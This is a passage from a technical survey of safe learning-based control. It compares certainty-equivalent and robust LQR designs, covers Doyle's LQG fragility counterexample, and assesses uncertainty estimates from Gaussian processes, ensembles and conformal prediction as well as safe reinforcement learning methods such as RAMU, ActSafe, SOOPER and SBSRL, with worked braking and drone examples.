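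Dean and colleagues found that a variant of their method that required stability but did not optimise the guaranteed cost performed nearly ten times better than the full version. Mania and colleagues explain that once the model is accurate enough, the stability requirement no longer restricts the choice of gain, so the variant gives the certainty-equivalent controller.

### When data are few

The linear bound turned out to understate what robust control can do. Fujinami and colleagues proved that the extra cost falls like 1/N for all three designs, once N passes a threshold that they call the burn-in time. What separates the designs in the long run is the factor in front of 1/N:

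- for certainty equivalence and domain randomization, tr(H F⁻¹)
- for robust control, d ‖H F⁻¹‖

F measures how much information one experiment gives about each parameter, H measures how strongly errors in the parameters raise the cost, and d is the number of parameters. The trace, tr, adds up the harm from all parameters, while the robust bound treats every parameter as if it were as harmful as the worst one. The three-variable test system has 18 unknown entries in A and B. If one entry contributed 1 to the trace and the other 17 contributed 0.1 each, the trace would be 2.7 and the robust factor would be 18. With a single unknown parameter, the trace and the robust factor are equal.

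Earlier work showed that no method can improve on the trace factor by more than a constant. Certainty equivalence therefore uses a large data set nearly as well as any method can, and so does domain randomization if its sampling region shrinks as data accumulate.

Robust control may have the advantage before that point. The proven burn-in time for certainty equivalence grows with the tenth power of the size of P. For robust control, it grows with the larger of P⁴ and 1/r², where r describes how far the parameters can vary while one gain still stabilises all the resulting systems. In the one-number example, r is 0.75, so P⁴ is the larger term, and the proven burn-in time is on the order of 10⁸ for robust control, compared with 10²⁰ for certainty equivalence. Neither is a realistic number of experiments. Fujinami and colleagues point out that these burn-in times are sufficient but not necessary,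 so the shorter one does not prove that robust control needs less data on a given system.

Their claims have different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The extra cost falls like 1/N for all three designs | proved, for large enough N |
| Certainty equivalence and domain randomization have the best possible leading factor, up to a constant | proved |
| The upper bound for robust control has a worse leading factor | proved |
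| Robust control really is less efficient with large data sets | conjecture, consistent with simulation |
| The upper bound on burn-in can be much lower for robust control than for certainty equivalence | proved |
| Domain randomization has a burn-in time between the other two | conjecture, consistent with simulation |

No theory yet shows that domain randomization is better than certainty equivalence when data are scarce. The proven burn-in time for domain randomization is longer, because Fujinami and colleagues could not rule out a gain that performs well on most of the sampled systems but badly near the true one.

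In simulations with 500 random repetitions, domain randomization and robust control both stabilised the three-variable system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, domain randomization overtook robust control and converged as fast as certainty equivalence. Domain randomization also beat certainty equivalence with little data on a simulated nonlinear pendulum, but that test did not include a robust controller. The three-variable system, which Dean and colleagues also used, favours the uncertainty-aware designs because it is slightly unstable and control effort is heavily penalised. A small underestimate of the instability therefore makes the certainty-equivalent gain too weak.

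All these rates also assume the real system is linear, so they leave out the error from fitting the wrong type of model.

### Doyle's counterexample

The controllers so far measured the whole state. Many real controllers have only partial, noisy measurements, such as position without speed. The optimal design for a linear system with Gaussian noise is then the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller, which has two parts. A Kalman filter estimates the state by combining the model's predictions with the measurements, and the regulator's gain acts on that estimate. The filter also uses the model, so a model error affects both the estimate and the gain.

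In continuous time and with the full state available, the linear quadratic regulator is guaranteed to remain stable if the actuators are more than half as strong as the model assumes, with no upper limit. This guarantee covers errors in actuator strength but not every kind of model error, so it doesn't apply to the one-number example, where the error is in a.

In 1978 John Doyle showed that the LQG controller has no such guarantee. The abstract of his paper reads, in full, "There are none." His counterexample has two state variables, and the controller measures only the first:

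dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here y is the measurement, v is measurement noise, and m is the true strength of the actuator, which the designer takes to be exactly 1. The blog post *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works through the algebra and arrives at two conditions that any stable closed loop must satisfy:

1 + (1 − m) d f > 0

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1) d f > 0

Here f is the size of the feedback gain, which grows as the designer penalises deviations more heavily, and d is the size of the filter gain, which grows with the disturbances the designer expects. If both are 10, the system is stable only if the actuator is at most 1% stronger or 8% weaker than modelled. If both are 10,000, an actuator that is one part in a million too strong makes the system unstable. Doyle could make the margin as small as he liked by choosing larger d and f. With both state variables measured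 and f = 10, the same system is stable whenever the actuator has at least 40% of its modelled strength.

Doyle's result means that optimality guarantees no minimum stability margin for an LQG controller, not that every LQG controller is fragile, so the designer has to check each case. The result is consistent with the squared-error bound that Mania and colleagues also proved for LQG control, because the constants in that bound depend on the system and can be enormous for a fragile one.

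Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, prove a lower bound on the extra control cost of any method that turns a fixed data set into a linear controller. The bound is high when small parameter errors greatly increase this cost and the experiments provide little information about those parameters. Variants of Doyle's example can have both properties. Giving the controller a longer history of measurements, a common remedy in reinforcement learning, cannot avoid the bound. The results also suggest that certainty equivalence is still the best method in the limit of unlimited data, but a fragile system may need a great deal of data to get near that limit. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend running experiments that target the parameters that matter most for control, and designing machines to be easier to control.

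### A low average cost is not a safety guarantee

These bounds limit the average quadratic cost, not how often the state leaves a safe set. An average cost does not distinguish a harmless deviation from one that crosses a limit. Suppose the state in the one-number example must stay between −10 and 10, and the noise has a variance of 1. With the correct model, the best gain leaves the state outside these limits in about 0.10% of steps. With an estimate of 1.04, the average cost is 3.9% higher and the state is outside in about 0.58% of steps. With an estimate of 1.06, the cost is 2.2% higher but the state is outside in only 0.016% of steps. Both errors raise the average cost by similarly small amounts, but the first produces about 35 times as many violations as the second.

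The optimal regulator's design does not include the limits, so its gain would be the same if they were −3 and 3. It would then violate them in about a third of all steps.

Some theorists have added safety constraints to the problem. They measure performance by regret, the extra cost that builds up over T steps while the controller is learning. Without constraints, certainty equivalence with some random exploration achieves regret of about √T, the best possible rate. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) achieves the same rate under safety constraints with an algorithm based on certainty equivalence.

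*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control …* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) extends the √T rate to systems with several state variables, under a chance constraint at every step. To keep the cost low, its algorithm first picks a policy that would perform well if the unknown system were favourable. To satisfy the constraint, it then blends that policy with one already known to be safe, until the result meets the constraint even if the system is unfavourable. The algorithm needs Gaussian noise, a known limit on the size of A and B, and a starting policy that satisfies the constraint with a margin.

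## How can a learned model show where it may be wrong?

A linear system has the same matrices A and B in every state, so a single confidence region describes the error of the whole model. Most robots are nonlinear, and a model fitted to their data can be accurate in one state and badly wrong in another. To account for this, a controller needs an error estimate for every state and action it might evaluate, including those missing from the data. Researchers usually get these estimates from a Gaussian process, an ensemble of neural networks, or the model's errors on data held back from training.

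### A Gaussian process with two measurements

A Gaussian process starts from a prior guess m at the unknown function and a kernel k, which relates its values at different inputs. Given measurements y with noise of standard deviation s, the prediction and its standard deviation at an input v are

mean(v) = m(v) + cᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

σ(v)² = k(v, v) − cᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ c

K contains the kernel values between the measured inputs, and c contains those between v and each measured input. The first formula corrects the prior guess, mostly using measurements taken near v. The second starts from the prior variance and subtracts the part the measurements explain.

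Suppose a car's braking depends on its speed, and let g(v) be its effective deceleration in a full stop from speed v, so that it needs v²/(2g(v)) metres to stop. The engineers' prior guess for g(v) is 6 m/s² at every speed, with a standard deviation of 1. Their kernel, exp(−(v − v′)²/32), has a length scale of 4 m/s, so the decelerations at speeds 4 m/s apart have a prior correlation of 0.61, and those at speeds 12 m/s apart have one of 0.01. Two braking tests, with noise of 0.1, give decelerations of 5.8 m/s² at 8 m/s and 5.4 m/s² at 12 m/s.

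Solving (K + s²I)⁻¹(y − m) gives the two tests weights of 0.25 and −0.74. At 16 m/s, the kernel values are 0.14 and 0.61, so the mean is 6 + 0.14 × 0.25 − 0.61 × 0.74 = 5.58. The tests explain 0.45 of the prior variance of 1, which leaves σ = 0.74. The same calculation at other speeds gives:

| Speed | Mean | σ | Mean ± 2σ | Stopping distance at the mean | At the bottom of the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
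| 10 m/s | 5.56 | 0.19 | 5.18 to 5.95 | 9.0 m | 9.6 m |
| 12 m/s | 5.41 | 0.10 | 5.21 to 5.61 | 13.3 m | 13.8 m |
| 16 m/s | 5.58 | 0.74 | 4.09 to 7.07 | 22.9 m | 31.3 m |
| 24 m/s | 5.99 | 1.00 | 3.99 to 7.99 | 48.1 m | 72.1 m |

Braking was weaker than expected in both tests, but the model's mean prediction at 24 m/s is still the prior guess because the test speeds were too far from 24 m/s to affect it. A controller that ignores uncertainty would use only this mean and plan to stop in 48 m.

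With a fixed kernel, the measured values y affect the mean but not σ. The width of the band depends on where the engineers measured, so a surprising result does not widen it.

To turn the band into a set of plausible dynamics, the designer picks a multiplier β and keeps every function that stays inside the band at every speed:

F = { g : |mean(v) − g(v)| ≤ β σ(v) for every v }

This can serve as the set F in a robust constraint, and a policy can then be trained to stay safe for every function in it. Vignola and colleagues use a multiplier for which F contains the true function with probability at least 1 − δ, at all inputs and throughout learning:

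β = B + √( 2(G + 1 + ln(d/δ)) )

B is the assumed limit on the norm, d is the number of state variables, and G is an upper limit on how much the measurements could reveal about the function. With B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the car example has G = 4.6 and β = 5.2. At 12 m/s the band is 5.4 ± 0.5 m/s², which is still useful. At 16 m/s, with so few data, the rigorous band is ±3.8 m/s², which is looser than the assumption B = 1, since that already implies that braking is within 1 m/s² of the prior guess at every speed.

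### A wrong multiplier or kernel

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, say practitioners use rules of thumb because of this looseness. The usual choice is β = 2, according to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025). In that paper, 2,862 of 10,000 runs of the SafeOpt tuning algorithm with this value tried an unsafe setting. The tighter bounds from 2021 are only slightly wider than those from the rule of thumb, but they still need a valid limit on the norm.

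The kernel matters just as much. Suppose the engineers had used a length scale of 16 m/s instead of 4, so that each test had more influence on predictions at distant speeds. The band at 16 m/s would shrink to between 4.79 and 5.61. A true value of 4.5 would fall inside the original band but outside this one. In that case, a car that allows for 4.79 would start braking 26.7 m from the wall but need 28.4 m to stop. The engineers could not have detected the problem from the two test results, which are about 1.2 times as likely under the longer length scale. The common practice of choosing the kernel settings that make the data most likely would therefore favour the unsafe length scale.

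Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate the same problem with a car on hilly ground and a stretch of road with no height measurements. The Gaussian process has a wide band across the gap when its kernel settings are suitable, but with unsuitable settings its predictions there are wrong and its band is narrow. They also note that the computation needed for fitting grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the data takes eight times the computation. Researchers therefore tend to use neural networks for robots with many joints and large data sets.

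### Ensembles and the trusted region

In a probabilistic ensemble, several neural networks are each trained on a different random resample of the same data. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The predicted variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, while disagreement between the networks represents epistemic uncertainty, because networks that fit the same data can still differ where there is no data.

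Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, turn the disagreement into a score by comparing the networks two at a time and averaging the results. For one state variable, if both networks predict the same noise s, their comparison reduces to

(difference between their means)² / (8s²)

Suppose three networks predict braking of 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 m/s² at 12 m/s, with s = 0.2. The score is 0.06. If they predict 4.6, 5.8 and 6.9 m/s² at 24 m/s, the score is 8.3. Dividing by the noise makes a given disagreement count for less where the system itself is erratic.

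A threshold κ₁ then marks where to trust the model. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), a group in Aachen, define the certain area as

E = { (x, u) : disagreement at (x, u) < κ₁ }

Their algorithms train a policy on simulated runs of the learned model and stop any run that leaves E. A safety filter can likewise treat leaving E as a failure. Small errors also add up inside E, so the algorithms estimate how much information about the real system is lost at each predicted step and stop the run when the total loss exceeds a second threshold, κ₂.

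Designers don't know in advance what score is too high, so the 2024 method estimates a threshold during training. It starts simulated runs in recorded states, where the model should be fairly accurate, and takes the 95% quantile of the scores at the first step. It then averages this value over training and multiplies it by a factor that the designer tunes. Fixed thresholds of 300 and 150 both destabilised learning on a simulated humanoid. A tuning factor that was too small also destabilised it, probably because the policy then trained on too narrow a range of states.

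Ideally, E would contain the states where the model's actual error is small, but measuring that error requires the true dynamics. Frauenknecht and colleagues knew the dynamics of a simulated pendulum, and there the areas of low disagreement and low error coincided. To use disagreement in place of error elsewhere, they have to assume that the networks can represent the system.

### Ranking errors and measuring their size

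An ensemble can rank its predictions correctly by reliability and still underestimate the size of their errors. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a published five-network model of a four-legged robot. After 100 predicted steps, the rank correlation between the networks' disagreement and their error was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. But only 4.6% of errors were smaller than one standard deviation of the networks' predictions, compared with the 68% expected from a correctly sized Gaussian error estimate.

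Coverage was low partly because the published code gives all five networks their average prediction as the next input at every step, which keeps their predictions close together. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. The networks also share most of their layers, so they can't disagree about anything those layers leave out. Even one step ahead, the errors were larger than the disagreement implied.

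A threshold like κ₁ mainly needs the disagreement to give a correct ranking, as does the published model's adjustable reward penalty, but a safety margin of βσ needs σ to be the correct size. Singh could restore 68% coverage at one standard deviation by rescaling the disagreement separately for each number of steps. Coverage at two standard deviations was still too low, and safety margins depend on those larger errors. The evidence comes from one robot, one gait and one data set, and Singh trained no policy, so the effect on safety is unknown.

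### When all the networks make the same mistake

Suppose every network in an ensemble learned from braking tests on dry roads, and none receives a measurement of the road surface. On ice, they will all predict a deceleration of about 6 m/s². Their predictions agree because the networks have the same data and inputs, so adding more networks would not reveal the error.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found this in a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. They trained three networks to predict the result of each push from camera images, then changed the simulator partway through a run. The table compares one-step predictions after each change with the same run without it:

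| Change | Error in block position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Floor becomes slippery | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block rises from 0 to 2 | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels | × 11.2 | × 1.00 |

An alarm based on disagreement went off in only 2% of the slippery runs, compared with 5% of normal runs, where it was a false alarm. A change in lighting, which doesn't affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction. Khan and Šiljak found that the networks had learned to use the block's position but ignore how it had responded to earlier pushes, which is the only visible sign of a slippery floor.

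The networks in the ensemble predict the next latent state rather than predicting images or positions directly. A latent state is a list of numbers that another network produces by compressing an image. Many robots that learn from cameras use such models.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied the latent model used by Dreamer, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on four simulated tasks with five training runs each. They started 50-step predictions from unfamiliar states. Disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen in familiar states, while the predicted body positions drifted further from the true ones. The model also systematically predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator.

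They attribute this to the latent model drawing its predictions towards states that were common in training, though they describe the visual evidence as observations rather than definitive findings. A comparable model using joint positions and speeds became unstable in unfamiliar states, but its disagreement was also high, so a threshold on disagreement would have caught the problem. In the latent model, a predicted run can return to a region of low uncertainty when the real robot would be somewhere else entirely.

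Other latent models also give useful scores only under limited conditions. Khan and Šiljak measured a rank correlation of 0.56 between disagreement and physical error one step ahead, but the relationship was close to chance over long predictions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* reports a 2026 test of five networks in which the correlation with error in the latent state was 0.68 for actions like those in training, but only 0.03 for random actions, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

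The error in predicting the next latent state, however, roughly doubled on the slippery floor. A controller can measure this error only after the robot has acted, but it can use past errors to bound the next one.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds a learned model's error using a high quantile of its errors on held-out data, without assumptions about the model or the distribution of its errors. For N held-out errors and an acceptable miss rate α, the bound is the r-th smallest error, where r is (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

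With 19 held-out errors and α = 10%, r is 18. If the next error arises in the same way as the other 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 errors are ranked from smallest to largest, so the probability that it is among the 18 smallest is 18/20, or 90%.

The argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 errors is equally likely. The coverage it guarantees is also only an average over situations, so a bound on stopping distance with 90% coverage could hold in 99% of slow stops and a much smaller share of fast ones.

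A learning controller breaks exchangeability because updating its policy changes the data it collects. Suppose the held-out errors in stopping distance are spread evenly between 0 and 1.5 m, so the 90% bound is about 1.35 m. The policy then learns to drive faster, and errors at the new speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 3 m. The bound now holds in only 45% of stops. Refitting the model adds to the problem because the held-out errors were measured on the old model.

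*ELLIPSE* (2026) reports results from a real robot that its operators drove over stairs with aggressive turns and zigzags. Error bounds set from clean demonstrations were the smallest of those compared and had the worst coverage. Adding artificially varied data to the calibration set improved coverage considerably but made the bounds much larger.

### What adaptive versions promise

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the bound after every step instead of assuming exchangeability. Let e(t) be 1 if the error at step t exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. The working miss rate then changes by

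α(t+1) = α(t) + q (α − e(t))

where q is a small step size. A miss lowers α(t), which makes the next bound larger, and each success makes it slightly smaller. If α(t) falls below zero, the bound becomes infinite, and a controller that has to respect it cannot approve any action.

This rule keeps α(t) between −q and 1 + q for any sequence of errors. Adding up the updates over T steps shows that the actual miss rate differs from α by at most (1 + q)/(qT). With α = 2% and q = 0.01, the guarantee allows a miss rate of up to 12% after 1,000 steps and 3% after 10,000.

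The guarantee covers the long-run frequency of misses, not the probability of a miss at any particular step. With α = 2%, one miss exactly cancels 49 successes. If a car passes close to a wall once every 50 steps, misses could occur at all of those steps and the overall miss rate would still be 2%.

In *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the adaptive method while a robot learns. Their model is control-affine, which means that for a given state, the predicted next state changes in proportion to the action. This makes safe actions quick to compute. The controller adds the conformal bound to the safety value that a control barrier function requires at the next step. Their theorem states a probability of safety at each step, which is more than the adaptive method guarantees.

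The simulated results are nevertheless strong. With α = 2%, all 100 experiments with a cart balancing a pole stayed safe throughout training, compared with 19 when the controller had the same barrier function but no error bound. For a quadrotor, 98 experiments stayed safe with the bound and none without it. But the violations without the bound were small. On average, the worst violation in an experiment went about 0.6% beyond the edge of the safe set for the cart and 1.4% for the quadrotor. A small fixed margin might have prevented most of them, but Zhou and colleagues did not include one in their comparison.

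## How can a policy be trained to stay safe under many plausible models?

An error estimate turns one learned model into a set of plausible models, and a policy that stays within its safety budget under the nominal model may exceed it under another. The most common safe reinforcement learning algorithms handle danger explicitly but are uncertainty-agnostic, because they train the policy to meet its budget in a single simulator or learned model.

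### The Lagrangian method

Write R(π) for a policy's expected total reward, C(π) for its expected total cost and d for the budget. The Lagrangian method trains the policy to maximise

R(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

and after each round of training updates the multiplier λ by

λ ← max(0, λ + α (C(π) − d))

where α is a small step size. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the price of violating the constraint. The price falls again while the policy is under budget.

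Training adjusts the penalty weight using only costs in the training environment. Suppose a car brakes from 12 m/s in a simulator where deceleration varies from stop to stop, with a mean of 6 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.3. A crash has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.05, and the reward favours late braking. Training produces a policy that starts braking about 13.1 m from the wall and crashes in 5% of simulated runs. If the real car's mean deceleration is 5.5 m/s², the same policy crashes in about half of its runs. Randomness within the simulator already uses the whole budget, leaving no margin for error in the simulator itself.

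Running the algorithm on the real car would eventually correct λ, but only in response to crashes.

### Robust constrained problems

A robust CMDP replaces the single training model with an uncertainty set F. The policy should maximise its worst-case reward while keeping its worst-case cost within the budget:

maximise min R(π, f) over f in F, subject to max C(π, f) ≤ d over f in F

The worst case for reward and the worst case for cost can come from different models. Suppose a drone has to fly quickly to a point near a wall, in a steady wind of unknown direction. A headwind is worst for reward because it makes the drone late, while a tailwind is worst for cost because it pushes the drone into the wall. The policy has to be safe in the tailwind and as fast as possible in the headwind, even though the two winds can't occur together.

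This breaks the Lagrangian method. In an ordinary CMDP, the algorithm can subtract λ times the cost from the reward at every step and solve a standard reinforcement learning problem. In the robust version, the reward comes from the headwind model and the cost from the tailwind model, so the two can't be combined into a standard problem in a single model. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with only two models in which the reward and cost gradients cancel out, so the algorithm stops at a suboptimal policy.

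One proposed remedy is the epigraph form. The algorithm sets a target for the worst-case reward, then measures how far the policy falls short of that target and how far its worst-case cost exceeds the budget. It changes the policy to reduce whichever gap is larger, so it never adds conflicting gradients together. If it can bring both gaps to zero, it tries a higher target, and otherwise a lower one.

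The paper originally claimed that this procedure always finds a near-optimal policy, but an erratum now says that the proof is wrong. In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain why no simple repair is possible. They give an example with two models, three states and no safety constraint, in which gradient descent can get stuck at a policy with a worst-case total of 0.505 because every small change to the policy raises that total, although another policy achieves 0.1. They also prove that finding a near-optimal robust policy under a safety constraint is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every problem unless P = NP.

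The hardness result holds even when uncertainty is assumed to be rectangular, which normally makes robust problems much easier. Rectangularity means that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action. For example, a drone of unknown mass may be treated as weighing 1.25 kg whenever it climbs and 0.75 kg whenever it descends. This lets an algorithm work out the worst case one step at a time, but it also makes policies more cautious than any real drone requires.

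Checking a policy is easier than finding a good one. If the uncertainty set is rectangular, dynamic programming can efficiently compute a policy's worst-case cost. If the set is a short list of models, the designer can evaluate the policy under each one. An algorithm that gets stuck may return a slow policy or fail to find one that meets the budget, but the designer can detect either problem before using the policy.

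### Giving bad models more weight

A milder approach is to average over plausible models but give the bad ones more weight. Queeney and Benosman (2023) describe one such method, RAMU, in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It needs data from only one training environment. For each recorded transition, RAMU generates five alternatives by stretching or shrinking the change in each state variable by up to 20%. It then estimates the future cost from each resulting state and takes a weighted average of the estimates. In Queeney and Benosman's setting, the weights from the worst estimate to the best are 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. If the estimates are 28, 16, 14, 12 and 10, the plain average is 16, but RAMU trains the policy as though the cost were 20.5. It treats reward the same way, with the most weight on the lowest estimate.

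Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to planning for the worst reweighting of the assumed models, within limits that the risk measure sets. The algorithm gets this protection by sorting five numbers instead of searching for the worst case. *Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar equivalence for another weighting scheme and reports better safety in simulation when disturbances affect the sensors and actuators as well as the dynamics.

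Queeney and Benosman trained policies for five simulated tasks with a cart-pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, then tested them in altered versions of the simulator. The table shows how often the policies met the safety constraint, with average reward and cost relative to standard safe reinforcement learning:

| Training method | Met the constraint | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
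| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU with extra weight on bad models | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomization over the parameter that changed in the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization over a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Training against an adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

The standard method here was CRPO, which updates the policy to increase reward while its cost is within budget and to reduce cost when it is not. Like Lagrangian methods, it measures cost only in the training environment.

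Most of RAMU's gain came from considering several models, since weighting them equally already raised the figure from 51% to 74%. Domain randomization helped much less when the designers varied the wrong parameter. RAMU avoids the need to guess the parameter by altering the predicted motion directly, but designers still have to choose the size of the alterations, and the robustness theorem covers only the models they assumed. Training with an adversary that took control of 5% of actions to raise costs gave slightly better safety than RAMU, but letting an adversary act on a real machine could be dangerous.

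*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) reports the same kind of test for a method that guards against the worst model instead of the worst weighting of models. The method was safe in 87% of test environments, compared with 80% for RAMU, but earned slightly less reward.

### Learning on the real machine

All these methods fix the range of plausible models before deployment. If the policy keeps learning on the real machine, new data can shrink that range, but every policy the learner tries must already be safe.

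*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) starts from at least one policy known to be safe. It then allows only policies whose expected cost is within budget under every plausible model, or that are close enough to such a policy that a bound on the difference covers them. Choosing the allowed policy with the highest reward can leave the learner stuck. For example, a car that always brakes gently collects no data on hard braking, so the model stays uncertain about it, and waiting longer to brake remains forbidden however good the brakes are.

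ActSafe therefore begins with a fixed number of episodes in which it ignores the reward and picks the allowed policy that will visit the most uncertain states and actions. As the model improves, the set of allowed policies grows. ActSafe then switches to maximising reward. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's expected cost stays within budget and the final policy is near-optimal among those the growing set can reach. The number of exploratory episodes in the proof grows with at least the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64.

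With Gaussian process models of a pendulum and a cart-pole, ActSafe incurred no safety cost during ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with only the mean model violated the constraints but ended with a higher reward. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks and approximated the search for the worst model. They didn't count violations during the first 200,000 steps of data collection, because a network with random weights cannot identify safe actions. After that, ActSafe had much lower safety costs than the baselines, but staying safe from the first step would have required some other source of knowledge.

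Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use the known safe policy throughout learning. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy act as long as

cost so far + pessimistic future cost < d

where the second term assumes that the proposed action is followed by the safe policy. If the budget is 10, the run has cost 4 so far and the pessimistic estimate is 3, the action goes ahead. If the run has cost 6 and the estimate is 5, the safe policy takes over. This makes SOOPER a kind of safety filter, as it checks each proposed action and can replace it.

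The new policy trains inside the learned model, where a run ends as soon as the safe policy would take over. The new policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the safe policy would earn from then on. It therefore learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can do better by itself, and the designers can use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with no cost constraint.

SOOPER gets the pessimistic cost without searching for the worst model by adding a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the cost at every predicted step. The multiple that the proof requires can be very large. It is about 15,000 for four state variables, a discount factor of 0.99, noise of 0.1, a maximum cost of 1 and an error band of five standard deviations. An uncertainty of 0.001 then adds 15 to the predicted cost of a step whose real cost cannot exceed 1, so a model would have to be extremely accurate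 before the new policy could act at all.

Under these conditions, Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode's expected cost stays within budget with high probability. They also bound the total reward lost during learning, which ActSafe's theorem does not. But the proof assumes that, from every state, the safe policy's expected future cost is no higher than the optimal policy's, so a policy that is safe only from the usual starting positions would not be enough.

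Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, training the starting policy with altered dynamics and then continuing on the unaltered simulator. SOOPER met the safety constraint throughout learning on all five tasks, while the baselines, including CRPO and a Lagrangian method, sometimes violated it. Across five repetitions on a real remote-controlled race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of a policy trained in a simulator and met the constraint throughout.

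### Constraints on sampled models

ActSafe's proof relies on a search for the worst plausible model that its implementation can only approximate. Vignola and colleagues replace that search with a finite list of models. Their algorithm, sampling-based safe reinforcement learning or SBSRL, has five steps:

1. **Sample.** Before learning starts, draw M random functions from the Gaussian process prior. Each one is a complete candidate for the dynamics.
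2. **Clip.** After every episode, update the Gaussian process and move any part of a function that lies outside the new error band to the edge of the band. If a function gives a braking deceleration of 3.5 m/s² at some speed and the data now imply at least 4.1, its value there becomes 4.1.
3. **Constrain.** Choose the policy with the highest reward under the mean model, but require its expected cost to be at most d − Δ under every one of the M functions.
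4. **Explore.** Also require the policy's run to pass through states and actions whose total predicted uncertainty reaches a threshold. If the policy with the highest reward already does so, this changes nothing.
5. **Stop.** When no policy that meets the safety constraint is informative enough, end the exploration and return the best policy that meets the safety constraint alone.

The amount Δ covers the gap between the samples and reality. Suppose that one of the functions, f′, is within ζ of the true dynamics f* in every state and for every action. For a system with D state variables, runs of T steps, a maximum cost of c per step and noise with standard deviation σ, Vignola and colleagues show that the expected costs under f′ and f* differ by at most

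Δ = ζ √D T² c / σ

A policy that meets the constraint on f′ therefore satisfies

C(π, f*) ≤ C(π, f′) + Δ ≤ d − Δ + Δ = d

Nobody knows which function is close to the true one, so the policy has to meet the constraint on all of them. Clipping keeps the close function close as long as the error band contains the true values, because it can only move a function towards them.

The algorithm stops exploring when no safe policy would be informative, at which point the model is already accurate for everything those policies might do. Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after finitely many episodes, and that the final policy is near-optimal among those the algorithm can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. For example, if a car can pass an obstacle on either side but every route in between hits it, an algorithm that starts with routes on the left may never find a faster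 one on the right.

### How many samples are enough?

The argument needs at least one close function. Vignola and colleagues use a theorem by which a single random function is close to the truth with probability at least

p = exp( −D (B²/2 + φ(ζ)) )

B is again the assumed limit on the norm. The small-ball exponent φ(ζ) describes how rarely a random function from the prior stays within ζ of the prior mean everywhere, and it grows as ζ shrinks. The probability that all M functions miss is at most (1 − p)^M. For this to be no more than δ, the algorithm needs

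M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

If δ = 0.05, B = 2 and the small-ball exponent is assumed to be 3, then with one state variable p is e⁻⁵, or 0.67%, and the bound requires about 440 samples. With two state variables, it requires about 66,000. With four, as for a cart on a track with a pole (two positions and two speeds), p is e⁻²⁰ and the bound requires about 1.5 billion. The policy would have to meet a separate constraint for each sample.

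An exponent of 3 is also optimistic. Suppose a run has 100 steps, the maximum cost is 1 per step, the noise is 0.1 and the designers can give up 0.5 of the budget. Even with one state variable, the formula for Δ then requires ζ to be 0.000005. If the prior standard deviation is 1, the probability that a random function comes that close to its mean at a single point is only four in a million. The exponent must therefore be above 12, and the bound requires more than five million samples.

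Vignola and colleagues reply that the bound is a worst case for a very general class of systems, and that far fewer samples gave safe policies in practice. They used 30 in the Gaussian process experiments. Under the original assumptions, with an exponent of 3, the theorem guarantees only an 18% chance that 30 samples include a close one if the system has one state variable, and a 0.14% chance if it has two. The proof therefore no longer supports the promised confidence level, and the evidence for safety comes from the experiments.

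A few samples can still work, plausibly because a sampled model can block an unsafe policy without matching reality everywhere. It only has to predict at least as much cost as the real system would incur under that policy. This protection weakens as the nominal model becomes more dangerously optimistic. For a car with a single unknown braking strength, 30 samples will almost certainly include one weaker than the truth if the truth is near the prior mean, but there is only about a 50% chance that any sample is as weak as the truth if true braking is two standard deviations below the mean.

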